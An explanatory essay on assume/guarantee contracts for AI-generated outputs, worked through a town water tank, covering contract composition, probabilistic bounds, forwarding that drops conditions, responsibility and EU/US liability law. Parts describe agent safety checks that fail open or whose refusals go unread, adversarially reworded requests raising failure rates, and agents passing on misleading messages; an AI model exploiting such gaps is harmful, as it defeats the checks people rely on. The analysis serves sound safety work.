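The composition formula doesn't help with either pair of contracts, because it applies to complete histories. A history in which both numbers change from 0 satisfies both saturated guarantees, because each process's failure violates the other's assumption. The formula therefore excludes that history from the joint assumption, so we can still conclude that both numbers stay at 0 only by assuming it.

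Kanno and colleagues prove exactly when plain contracts of this kind are enough for a network. In a diagram of the network, an arrow runs from one part to another whenever the first could violate something the second assumes about it. If every part meets its contract, the network is certain to meet its overall specification if and only if each part's required behaviour satisfies its neighbours' assumptions about it and the arrows never form a loop.

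Safety properties allow loops if the contracts follow the slightly stronger rule from the first section, that a guarantee must outlast its assumption by one step. The rule also covers the starting state, so each part must start correctly whatever the others do. The induction then works, provided that the outside assumption and the parts' guarantees together imply what each part assumes. Abadi and Lamport credit the first theorem of this strength to Misra and Chandy's *Proofs of Networks of Processes* (1981), which covers processes that communicate only through messages.

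Suppose the valve works only if the water pressure is high enough, which requires a tank level of at least 2.6 metres when the valve program sets the cap at the start of each hour. The valve and the tank program now rely on each other. If the level starts at 3 metres, the valve can limit demand for the first hour. The level therefore ends that hour at 2.6 metres or more, which lets the valve work for the second hour, and so on. If the level started at 2 metres, the valve would not work in the first hour, so the argument could not begin.

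A deadline can expose a bad loop. "c equals 1 within five steps" is a safety property because it fails at a definite moment. A process that only copies d doesn't satisfy the stronger contract for this property. If d is 0 for four steps, the assumption has not yet failed, so c would have to be 1 by the fifth step, which copying d cannot ensure. An examiner who requires deadlines would reject both processes before anyone connected them.

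If no proof of the stronger contract is available, the examiners can treat all the parts in a loop as one component and prove that component's guarantee. This makes the proof larger, but it is sometimes the only choice, since Kanno and colleagues know of no general method for building controllers that keep their guarantees one step longer. Circular and non-circular proofs can in principle achieve the same things, since Namjoshi and Trefler (2010) show how to turn each kind into the other.

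### Parts that affect the same world

Two proofs can also conflict when neither contract mentions the other part. Suppose the second town installs the tank program on an identical tank. The two programs share no variables and never exchange a message, but their pumps draw from the same well, which yields at most 70 cubic metres an hour. Either pump alone can get its 60, so each town checks this clause and finds that it holds. If each town then uses 40 cubic metres an hour, their combined use of 80 exceeds what the well can supply. With both levels starting at 3 metres, at least one tank will reach 1 metre within 40 hours.

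*Proof-Carrying Contracts*, by Ciliberto and colleagues, gives a condition that rules out such conflicts. Contract designers can package a tool with its model, the records it keeps and the proofs about them as a capability module that many contracts can reuse. A travel contract might combine a payment module with a booking module. The designers prove coverage and fidelity for each module separately, including for periods when it is idle. The modules are compatible if, whatever happens when they run together, each module's proof allows for the part that concerns that module.

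The payment module's tool enters each instruction in a register before sending it, and the module's proof relies on two conditions:

- only this tool changes the register, and it never removes an entry;
- only this tool sends payment instructions, and nobody changes their terms afterwards.

A hotel might charge an earlier payment while the agent is booking another room. The payment module is idle then, but its proof allows for charges from instructions already in the register, so the two modules are compatible in this respect.

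The booking tool might use a website that has stored the family's card and automatically takes a 200-euro deposit. If the register shows 1,900 euros, the family has then committed 2,100, which is over budget. The booking tool never touched the register, and its own proof may be correct, but it broke the payment module's second condition. Somebody therefore has to examine what each tool does in the outside world while the others wait, in addition to keeping the modules' records separate.

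If the modules are compatible, their proofs of coverage and fidelity combine without a new proof for every pair. Adequacy doesn't combine this way, because a budget may apply to several modules at once. With two payment providers, for example, a proof for each module can show that charges stay within its own recorded limits, but the contract still needs a clause that keeps the sum of those limits within the 2,000-euro budget.

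A designer who adds a record that connects two modules has to recheck the existing tools. Suppose a new register lists completed purchases, and each entry means that the hotel is still holding the room. The existing cancellation tool doesn't change this register, but it can make an entry false.

### Chains that hold most of the time

Many assumptions usually hold, but not always. Suppose the gauge is accurate on 99 percent of days, the operator respects the demand limit on 98 percent, and the fire brigade keeps to the river on 97 percent. The chance that all three assumptions hold on a given day depends on how their failures overlap.

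1. The chances of failure are 1, 2 and 3 percent.
2. The chance that at least one condition fails cannot exceed the sum, 6 percent. It equals 6 percent if no two ever fail on the same day.
3. All three therefore hold on at least 94 percent of days, whatever the dependence between them.
4. If they are independent, all three hold on 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.97 = 94.1 percent of days.
5. If the failures overlap as much as possible, all three hold on 97 percent, the figure for the weakest condition.

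The range is narrow for three conditions, but it widens as the chain gets longer. If 100 conditions each hold 99 percent of the time, the chance that all of them hold could be anything from 0 to 99 percent. If the conditions were independent, it would be 37 percent.

*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) shows that the product is a guaranteed minimum for two components that share no random input. A storm that can cut power to both the valve and the pump would be a shared input.

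For the three layers of checks on their care-home robot, Bensalem and colleagues give the minimum in step 3 and also the chain rule

P(all hold) = P(first) × P(second | first) × P(third | first and second),

where the vertical bar means "given that". This is exact and needs no independence. It does require testers to measure each layer on what the earlier layers actually let through. A figure from a separate laboratory test may not apply.

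#### An error in the published bounds

Bensalem and colleagues also present a bound that uses data on how often layers fail together. In their example, the three layers hold 95, 90 and 92 percent of the time, each pair fails together 2 percent of the time, and all three fail together 0.4 percent of the time. The individual failure rates add up to 23 percent, so all three layers hold at least 77 percent of the time. They add the three pair rates to this minimum to get 83 percent, which they call a lower bound. But the exact value from their numbers is 82.6 percent, so 83 percent is too high to be a lower bound.

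The sum of the failure rates counts a day twice if two layers fail on it, and adding back the pair figures corrects this. A day on which all three layers fail then gets one correction too many, so the result is an upper bound. Leaving out one of the pair figures fixes this, because all three layers cannot fail together more often than any two of them do. The result is then a valid minimum of 81 percent.

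Their chain rule gives 85.7 percent for the same example. Since both formulas are exact, the inputs must be inconsistent. The calculation assumes that the second layer holds 94 percent of the time when the first does, which would mean that the first two layers fail together 4.3 percent of the time, not 2 percent. The numbers are illustrative, but a certificate with the same mistakes would overstate how much safety the data support.

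#### Chains and redundant checks

If each part's failure rate stays the same, coinciding failures make a chain more reliable, because every link must hold, but make redundant checks less reliable, because one working check is enough.

| | Failures never coincide | Independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain: both links hold | 90% | 90.25% | 95% |
| Redundant checks: both miss the error | 0% | 0.25% | 5% |

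When failures coincide, the chain fails on fewer days, but redundant checks let through 20 times as many errors as they would if they failed independently.

Bensalem and colleagues confuse the probability that at least one layer fails with the probability that all the layers fail together. They write that when failures are positively correlated, assuming independence "overestimates the joint failure probability", so their bounds are merely cautious. That is correct for the first probability, but assuming independence underestimates the second. Later they warn that more frequent joint failures increase the true risk to the system. In a chain whose links each keep the same failure rate, they lower it. The warning would be right if the robot's designers also expected one layer to catch another's mistakes.

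A contract should therefore state the role of each check. If a second language model reviews the memo about the pump, the waterworks is relying on redundancy. It can justifiably multiply 5 percent by 5 percent only if the two models' errors are independent. Two copies of the same model may well make the same mistake, as both of Ariane 5's reference units failed on the same number.

#### Estimating the figures for language models

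Establishing even one such percentage takes many tests. To show with 95 percent confidence that a link fails at most 1 percent of the time, testers need 299 independent trials without a failure. To show with the same confidence that two redundant checks both miss the same error at most 0.25 percent of the time, they need 1,197 independent test errors, each caught by at least one check.

Bensalem and colleagues discuss several reasons why language models make this harder. Each step of an agent's work depends on the steps before it, so a thousand steps from one session are not a thousand independent trials. The same instruction can produce a different plan each time. When several layers use the same model, their failures are linked in ways that testing each layer separately doesn't reveal. When the developer updates the model, the contracts can stay the same, but the testers have to measure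 the probabilities again.

Estimation errors also add up. If testers know each of three failure rates only to within one percentage point, they know the minimum for the chain only to within three percentage points.

A failure rate also depends on who chooses the inputs. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which leading language models failed to recognise 12 percent of requests outside their assigned task. When the testers reworded the requests to mislead the models, the figure rose to 71 percent. A rate measured in ordinary use therefore doesn't predict the rate under attack, and a contract that includes such a rate needs a clause about where the inputs come from. Bensalem and colleagues describe their bounds as a target for certification that can't yet be used as certificates.

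For now, the minimum in step 3 is the safest figure to put in a contract, because it requires only one number for each link. If it is too low to be useful, removing a link, for instance by replacing a human promise with a lock, is usually better than arguing that the failures are independent.

### Editing and forwarding

All these calculations assume that each recipient passes on what it received. Suppose the operator forwards the repair memo to the mechanic as "The pump can stay off for five hours." The limit of 40 cubic metres an hour is still part of the joint assumption, because nobody in the chain has secured it, but the mechanic doesn't know about it.

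Refinement provides a test for such changes. A recipient can safely replace a contract with any contract that the original refines, so the new version may assume more or promise less. "If demand stays below 30, the pump can stay off for five hours" is a safe rewording because its assumption is stricter than necessary. The operator's version assumes less than the original but promises just as much, so it needs a new proof, and none exists.

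A person who forwards an output can therefore pass each condition on, replace it with a stricter one, or discharge it. If the operator agrees to watch the flow meter and call the mechanic back when demand gets too high, the mechanic no longer needs the limit of 40. The mechanic instead has to stay within reach of a telephone and be able to reassemble the pump in time, and can meet both of these conditions.

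The risk of losing a condition can grow each time the memo is forwarded. If each person who forwards it keeps the condition nine times out of ten, the condition survives three forwardings between 70 and 90 percent of the time, or 73 percent if the omissions are independent. The composition formula can help keep the memo short by showing which conditions another link in the chain already guarantees, since the next recipient doesn't need those.

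How easily a recipient can detect a change depends on the kind of output. In proof-carrying code, the recipient's check already catches unsafe edits to a program, but a plan can become unsafe even if nobody edits its commands. The alternating pump schedule was safe for 11 hours from a level of 3 metres. If the operator leaves the pump off for four hours first, the level may be down to 1.4 metres when the schedule starts, and it can fall below 1 metre in the schedule's third hour. The contract should therefore require a plan to include its starting conditions, so that the program that carries it out can check them.

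For text, a program can compare the forwarded words with the original, but it cannot determine in general whether a difference matters. The waterworks could store the conditions in a separate field of each message and have a gate block any message in which that field is empty. This would prevent accidental omissions in forwarded messages, but someone could still leave out the conditions when relaying a message by telephone.

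The same problem arises faster among AI agents that exchange messages. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that their three layers certify nothing about messages between agents, and that these messages can lead an agent to false beliefs even if none is openly malicious. They propose a further layer that traces every instruction back to a verified person. This layer would stop an impostor's instruction but let the operator's shortened memo through, because the operator is a verified person entitled to send it. To catch the memo, the layer would also have to check that the instruction still came with its conditions.

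## Deciding who answers for each assumption

Even if the limit of 40 cubic metres an hour reaches the mechanic unchanged, the town can still use 55. Somebody has to answer for the limit, which can mean keeping use within it, noticing when use exceeds it, containing the damage or paying for it. One party rarely does all four jobs well.

### The candidates

For most outputs there are five candidates. In the tank example they are

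- the developer, which is the company that runs the AI system and employs the examiners;
- the operator of the gate, which may be a separate firm;
- the deployer, the organisation that uses the output in its work, here the waterworks;
- the recipient, such as the operator on duty;
- third-party services, such as the power company, the pump's maintenance contractor and the fire brigade.

The developer can most easily check anything that is the same in every town. One careful check of the compiler covers every waterworks that uses the program, and the developer knows exactly which facts the proof uses. But the developer has never seen the tank, and a technician from the waterworks can compare the gauge with a measuring rod in minutes.

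Noticing a failure doesn't help if the person who notices can't act on it. In the fire described earlier, the hoses alone take at least 80 of the 120 cubic metres an hour, which is more than the pump can supply, so the tank would keep losing water even if the waterworks cut off every household. The contract therefore has to give the fire brigade a job, although the brigade had no part in choosing the program.

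The developer benefits from adding clauses to the assumption, because each one makes the guarantee easier to prove and moves a risk to the waterworks. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid an accident most cheaply should bear its cost. A developer who had to pay for damage caused by a slightly inaccurate gauge would have an incentive to allow for such errors in the proof. The waterworks can create part of this incentive by treating every assumption as undischarged until a named party has accepted it.

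The party best able to prevent a failure may be unable to pay for the damage. The economist Steven Shavell described this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a self-employed mechanic has savings of 20,000 euros and makes a mistake with the pump that costs the town 2 million, the mechanic can lose only the 20,000, and so has too little financial reason to be careful. The mechanic may still be the right person to reassemble the pump, but an insurer or the waterworks has to cover the damage.

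Giving every remaining job to the person on site can make them what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control. An operator who answers for the demand limit needs a flow meter, enough time, and the authority to call out the fire brigade.

### Four ways of handling an assumption

Ciliberto and colleagues distinguish four ways of handling the conditions behind a proof-carrying contract. The tank's demand limit could involve all of them.

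- **Proof.** The valve program's proof secures the limit for as long as the valve has power.
- **Assigned responsibility.** The fire brigade commits to drawing its water from the river. The contract records who must provide evidence for this commitment and who answers if it fails.
- **Mitigation.** A flow meter raises an alarm when demand passes 40. The risk is smaller, but somebody still has to estimate what is left of it.
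- **Accepted risk.** The town knows that a burst main could drain the tank before any alarm, and goes ahead anyway.

The conditions form a tree, with the safety of the world at the top and the conditions that support each claim below it. Engineers call such an argument, together with its evidence, an assurance case. Each branch ends in a condition that nobody has derived from another, and the parties have to assign it to someone, mitigate the risk that it fails, or accept that risk.

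Accepting a risk takes the least work, so it is the easiest option to misuse. The town council can accept the risk that a burst main poses to its own pump and budget, but a resident who falls ill after the tank runs dry never accepted that risk.

#### Why a promise to pay is not evidence

Suppose the maintenance contractor assures the town that a mechanic will always be on call, and promises to pay 50,000 euros if the town suffers damage because nobody was. The tank's guarantee depends on a mechanic actually being on call, which doesn't follow from the promise to pay.

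The contractor may even save money by breaking the condition. Suppose that keeping a mechanic on call costs 3,000 euros a year, and that without one the chance of damage is 2 percent a year. The expected payment is 1,000 euros a year, so the contractor saves 2,000 by having nobody on call. Keeping a mechanic would be cheaper only if the promised sum were above 150,000 euros and the contractor could pay it.

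A firm's promise to pay a large sum if an assumption proves false is weak evidence that the assumption is true. A firm that knows its own records presumably expects not to pay, but it may be insured or wrong. Ciliberto and colleagues therefore recommend recording the evidence for each assumption separately from the name of the party that answers for it.

They also suggest deposits, insurance and automatic refunds. An automatic refund adds its own assumptions, namely that a program can tell from its records when a refund is due and that the money will be available then. A slowly drifting gauge, for instance, produces no record that could trigger a refund.

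### Practice in other industries

Car suppliers often have to build a part before they know which car will use it. ISO 26262, the international standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, calls such a part a "safety element out of context". The supplier of a microcontroller, for example, might assume that another component will cut the power when the chip reports a fault. The supplier develops the chip on that basis and states the assumption in the chip's documentation. The company that builds the chip into a car must then confirm that the assumption holds in the car's actual design. If it doesn't, somebody has to change the car or the chip, or show that the difference doesn't affect safety. The standard also requires companies that develop a system together to agree in writing on who does which safety task.

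The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating the security of IT products, separates what the product must achieve from what its surroundings must achieve. The requirements on the surroundings, called "security objectives for the operational environment", might include trustworthy administrators and a locked server room. The vendor has to link every assumption to at least one of these objectives. The evaluators examine the product and its manuals, but take the objectives for the environment as given. In 2002, evaluators certified Windows 2000 against a profile that assumed a non-hostile and well-managed user community, so the certification offered little assurance about a computer exposed to attackers on the internet.

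The developers of seL4, an operating-system kernel with a machine-checked proof of correctness, publish the proof's assumptions on their website. The proof assumes that the hardware, the start-up code and a small amount of assembly code work correctly. Devices that can write directly to memory must be switched off or trusted, because they can bypass the kernel's protection. On some processors, a further proof covers the translation into machine code, so the compiler no longer has to be assumed correct. The list is precise enough for an engineer to check each assumption, but it doesn't identify who is responsible for doing so.

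The car standard comes closest to what an AI output needs, because it requires one company to confirm another's assumptions. This works partly because carmakers employ safety engineers who can read a chip supplier's documents. A small waterworks may have no such engineers, so it should ask the developer or an independent reviewer to confirm the assumptions on site.

### Missing checks in programs that call language models

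Agent software falls well short of this practice. *When Code Becomes an LLM Call* (Weng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 40 popular open-source agent systems with 13.4 million lines of code and found 496 call sites, where a program sends a request to a language model and acts on the reply. The replies contained 917 separate outputs, and 48 percent of these could determine what the program did next or were run as code. Of that group, 73 percent went only to the program or to other models, so a contract that makes a human operator answer for one of those outputs assigns responsibility to someone who never sees it.

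Code doesn't show which checks are missing, so the researchers needed an independent standard to compare it against. One AI agent described what each call was for, leaving out how the program checked it. A second agent used only this description to work out which constraints the call needed. A third agent listed the constraints in the code without seeing the second agent's list, and a fourth compared the two lists. Three of the researchers reviewed some of the results in full and a sample of the rest.

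| Result for 2,699 expected constraints | Share |
|---|---|
| The program enforces the constraint | 37% |
| It enforces the constraint only for some values, conditions or paths | 39% |
| It has no corresponding check | 15% |
| It permits what the constraint forbids | 5% |
| It enforces the constraint too late or too weakly | 4% |

At 82 percent of the call sites, the program ran checks both before and after the call, but only 5.3 percent of the sites met every expected constraint, so counting checks would have given a much better impression. Many checks confirm that a reply has the right format but not that the program should act on it. Two-thirds of the constraints in the prompts, the instructions sent to the models, were requests that no code enforced.

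Some of the checks had no effect. An optional safety feature in Google's Gemini CLI asks a model whether a proposed action complies with a policy. If the reply is empty or unreadable, or the request fails, the program treats the action as allowed. In Skyvern, which operates web browsers, the policy check correctly refused a click, but the code that performs clicks never read the refusal.

The figure of 63 percent unmet constraints overstates the danger. Other analysts might expect fewer constraints, and most of the 1,697 gaps could do little harm. Weng and colleagues judged 290 of them technically exploitable, and in 114 of those the missing constraint contributed to the danger. These 114 gaps came from 60 underlying faults, and the researchers triggered 38 of them. Small changes to the code stopped all 38 original exploits, but only 23 of the fixes also blocked every variant.

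Of the 22 faults that could not be triggered, 15 stayed harmless because the model or its hosting service declined to produce the dangerous value. In those cases, the program depends on an assumption about one particular model. Whoever replaces that model should have to test the assumption again, even if the program's code hasn't changed.

### The law in December 2026

The parties can divide most of these jobs among themselves, but the law fixes some of them.

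#### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). An AI system in a sandbox is therefore largely outside the Act until someone connects it to real equipment, such as a pump.

The Act's strictest duties concern "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) lists critical infrastructure, including safety components in the water supply, among the areas covered. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for areas such as infrastructure, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as lifts and medical devices. High-risk systems for public authorities that are on the market before the duties apply have until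 2 August 2030 to comply, unless their design changes significantly.

Whether these rules would cover the tank depends partly on the form of the output. A finished program that only compares a reading with 3 metres is probably not an AI system in the Act's sense, even though an AI system wrote it. An AI system that sends hourly pump commands meets the Act's definition, but whether it is a safety component could still be disputed. The 2026 regulation includes any component whose failure endangers health, while a recital in the original Act describes the safety components of infrastructure as ones the infrastructure could function without.

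For high-risk systems, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must write instructions that explain the system's limits and the foreseeable circumstances that could make it dangerous. The deployer must follow these instructions. According to Steptoe's *Obligations for Deployers of High-risk AI systems* (2024), the deployer must also monitor the system, and must suspend its use and inform others if a risk appears. Blue Note Logic's *Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems* also quotes the requirements that the people who oversee the system have "competence, training and authority" and that the deployer make sure any input data it controls is suitable. For the tank, that data is the gauge readings.

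An assumption in the instructions becomes legally binding, but only if somebody can comply with it. The waterworks doesn't control the town's taps, so it can't obey "demand must not exceed 40", but it can obey "watch the flow meter, and call the fire brigade if a fire pushes demand above 40".

Under the current text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, a deployer can also become the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives another system a high-risk purpose. A town that connected a general-purpose chatbot to its pump might do the last of these. The original provider would then have to disclose known limitations and failure modes and give the town technical access for tests, unless it had clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the town with all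 of a provider's duties and no right under this article to the information it needs. The town should secure that information by contract before it connects the chatbot.

Companies that supply components for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's provider on what information and help they will give. Free and open-source tools such as Lean are exempt, unless they are general-purpose AI models. The provider therefore has no such agreement to rely on when somebody finds another error in Lean's kernel, so it has to plan to recheck its proofs itself.

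#### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act regulates companies' conduct, but other laws cover compensation for injured people. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) points out that its recitals treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. The directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives 9 December as the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

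A program can satisfy its formal contract and still be legally defective. The test is whether the product provides the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider its reasonably foreseeable use as well as its instructions. Fires are foreseeable in any town, so a court could find the tank program defective for letting the tank run dry during one, even though the contract stated the limit of 40. The list of assumptions might help the developer as evidence of a clear warning, or hurt the developer as evidence that it knew of a danger it could have removed cheaply.

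Suppose the program is part of a pump controller made by another manufacturer. The tank runs dry, dirt gets into the pipes, and a resident falls ill and loses 100,000 euros. If a court finds that a defect in the program made the controller defective, the resident can claim the full amount from either manufacturer. The fire brigade's part in emptying the tank doesn't reduce the claim. The manufacturer that pays can try to recover money from the other, unless it has waived that right. The directive expressly recognises such waivers when they protect small software companies.

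Only natural persons can claim under the directive, and not for property they use exclusively for work. If the waterworks wants the developer to pay for a burnt-out pump, it has to rely mainly on their contract.

Liability for text is less certain. The recitals exclude information from the definition of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice ruled under the previous directive that a newspaper was not a defective product even though its health column contained a dangerous mistake. The column told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The same reasoning might protect the author of a bad memo about a pump. But the AI system that wrote the memo is software, so an injured person could argue that the system is the defective product.

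#### Warnings and intermediaries in the United States

US product liability is mostly state law. The American Law Institute's influential summary, *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), treats a product with inadequate warnings as defective, but it doesn't let a warning excuse a danger that the manufacturer could reasonably have removed by a safer design. A developer who can easily allow for gauge errors should therefore do so instead of warning about them.

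Sometimes it is enough to warn an intermediary. Drug companies usually meet their duty to warn by informing the doctor, who knows the patient. That is not enough if the company has reason to know that no doctor will assess the individual patient, as in some mass vaccinations. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), a case about an asbestos supplier, the California Supreme Court similarly held that a supplier may leave it to a knowledgeable buyer to warn the end users, but only if it actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to do so. By analogy, a developer that warned only the waterworks would need good reason to believe that the mechanic would hear about the demand limit. An AI agent known to drop conditions when it summarises would not be a suitable intermediary.

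In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime law case, the US Supreme Court considered products that become dangerous only when combined with another company's part. It held that the manufacturer must warn users if its product requires the part, it has reason to know that the combination is likely to be dangerous, and it has no reason to believe that users will realise this. The developer of a tank program that needs a gauge might face a similar argument if it knew that common gauges tend to stick.

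US courts have also been reluctant to treat ideas as products. In 1991, a federal appeals court rejected a claim by two readers of a mushroom encyclopedia who had sued its publisher after becoming seriously ill from mushrooms they picked. The court distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them as technical tools. The table of permitted repair times in the improved memo looks more like a chart than like the encyclopedia. In 2025, a federal court in Florida let product-liability claims about a chatbot app proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed.

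#### Limits on shifting liability by contract

Under the EU directive, no contract can limit or exclude a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. In the United States, a disclaimer generally doesn't defeat a claim for personal injury caused by a new product. Businesses have much more freedom to divide financial losses among themselves.

The developer and the waterworks can't transfer the AI Act's duties just by agreeing that somebody else will pay the fine. Their agreement also doesn't bind the fire brigade or the residents, who never signed it. A clause that makes the waterworks "responsible for all assumptions" may decide who finally bears a resident's loss, but the developer may still have to pay the resident first.

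### Notice and recall

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, explain how older industries keep track of such conditions over time. A safety case is an assurance case that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Engineers maintain it from the first design until the system is retired. Feakins and colleagues criticise researchers on advanced AI for concentrating on the moment of deployment, when the argument is often that tests found no dangerous behaviour. They warn of "paper safety", in which the document only confirms a decision already made.

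The AI researchers they criticise do recommend monitoring after release, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis. But the criticism is sound for assumptions about recipients, because tests before release can't show that the fire brigade will still use the river in five years.

When an assumption fails, the parties named in the contract should

1. stop relying on the guarantee and switch to the fallback;
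2. notify everybody who has the output;
3. use the tree of conditions to find other contracts that depend on the same assumption;
4. prove the guarantee again under a weaker assumption, restore the old one, or withdraw the output.

The second step requires a list of recipients. The *Restatement* says that a seller must warn customers after the sale if a reasonable seller would do so. This depends on how serious the risk is, whether the seller can identify the people at risk, whether they are likely to be unaware of it, and whether a warning would reach them and be useful. A developer that keeps no list may therefore have a weaker legal duty to warn, so the contract should require a list. The *Restatement* imposes a duty to recall only if an authority orders a recall or the seller voluntarily begins one and carries it out carelessly. The EU directive is stricter about updates. A manufacturer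 that still controls its software can't escape liability by showing that a defect appeared after the sale, if the defect is due to a missing safety update.

The form of the output determines what a recall can achieve. The waterworks can replace a program and cancel the remaining commands in a plan. It can close a gate to further actions, though it can't take back water that has already left the tank.

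Text is the hardest output to withdraw, because readers may have copied it, forwarded it or remembered it. In a 1994 experiment by Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, people read reports about a warehouse fire. One report mentioned oil paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said the cupboard had been empty. Many readers still used the paint and gas to explain the fire, even though they remembered the correction.

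It is therefore better to give a text an expiry time from the start. The water level can fall 2 metres during the five-hour pump repair, so the repair has to start at 3 metres or more. The level can fall from the memo's 3.2 metres to 3 in half an hour, so the memo should expire 30 minutes after the reading. If an assumption fails before then, the correction should tell the operator what to do, such as "leave the pump running", because a retraction alone doesn't. A lock on the pump's power switch can also stop a repair by someone who didn't get the correction.

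### Who answers for the water tank

The table below shows who answers for each of the main assumptions about the tank. Some of the time limits in the table follow from the contract that allows for gauge errors of 0.1 metres and keeps the level between 2.5 and 3.6 metres.

- If the pump won't start, the tank can't reach 1 metre in less than (2.5 − 1) / 0.4 = 3.75 hours.
- If the pump won't stop, the tank can't reach 5 metres in less than (5 − 3.6) / 0.5 = 2.8 hours.
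- If the program stops but the pump keeps obeying the last command, the next reading must come within 3.8 hours of the last one, because 0.1 + 0.5 × 3.8 = 2.

| Assumption | Handling | Who answers for it | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level is in the proved range at the start | Mitigation: check with a measuring rod | Operator on duty | Don't start the program |
| Normal demand stays between 10 and 40 cubic metres an hour | Mitigation: flow meter | Waterworks | Find the cause and start the fallback if necessary |
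| **In a fire, somebody can bring demand below 60** | Assigned responsibility, with a yearly drill | Fire brigade moves its hoses; operator on duty calls it | **Act within 80 minutes of the alarm** |
| The pump adds 60 cubic metres an hour on command, and nothing otherwise | Assigned responsibility | Maintenance contractor | Switch it off within 2 hours 48 minutes, or restore supply within 3 hours 45 minutes |
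| The tank has the stated shape and no leaks | Mitigation: inspection | Waterworks | Repair the tank and check the proof against any change |
| The gauge is accurate to 0.1 metres | Mitigation: measuring rod and alarm for a stuck gauge | Waterworks technician; operator on duty answers the alarm | Control the pump by hand within 45 minutes of the alarm |
| The installed program follows the proved rule | Proof | Developer supplies the proof; waterworks has it rechecked | Control the pump by hand until a corrected program passes |
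| The proof checker, compiler and runtime work correctly | Mitigation: several checkers and tests; accepted risk for the rest | Developer follows error reports and notifies the waterworks | Recheck the proof and test the program again |
| The program runs every hour | Mitigation: alarm for a missed reading | Waterworks | Restart it within 3 hours 48 minutes of the last reading |
| The well can supply the pump | Assigned responsibility | Both towns that share the well, by written agreement | Take turns pumping and reduce demand |
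| A level between 1 and 5 metres gives the town what it needs | Accepted risk, reviewed yearly | Town council, on the water engineer's advice | Change the limits and prove the guarantee again |
| No burst main empties the tank before an alarm | Accepted risk | Town council | Shut off the main and supply water by lorry |

The fire is the only case in which the waterworks depends on another organisation to act within minutes. It could divide the 80 minutes as follows:

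1. The alarm calls the operator on duty, and calls a deputy if nobody answers within 10 minutes.
2. The deputy has another 10 minutes to answer.
3. Whoever answers has 5 minutes to check the flow meter and call the fire brigade.
4. The brigade has 40 minutes to move its hoses to the river.

This takes 65 minutes at most. The level is 1.8 metres when the alarm sounds and falls by 0.6 metres an hour, so it is still at least 1.15 metres when the hoses are in the river.

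The brigade may refuse to move the hoses while people are trapped in a burning building, and no contract should require it to, so the operator needs a second option. If households are drawing 40 cubic metres an hour, cutting them off slows the fall in the tank's level to 0.2 metres an hour. If the operator does this 25 minutes after the alarm, when the level is 1.55 metres, the tank stays above 1 metre for another 2 hours and 45 minutes. The town council has to authorise the cutoff in advance, because there will be no time to call a meeting during the fire.
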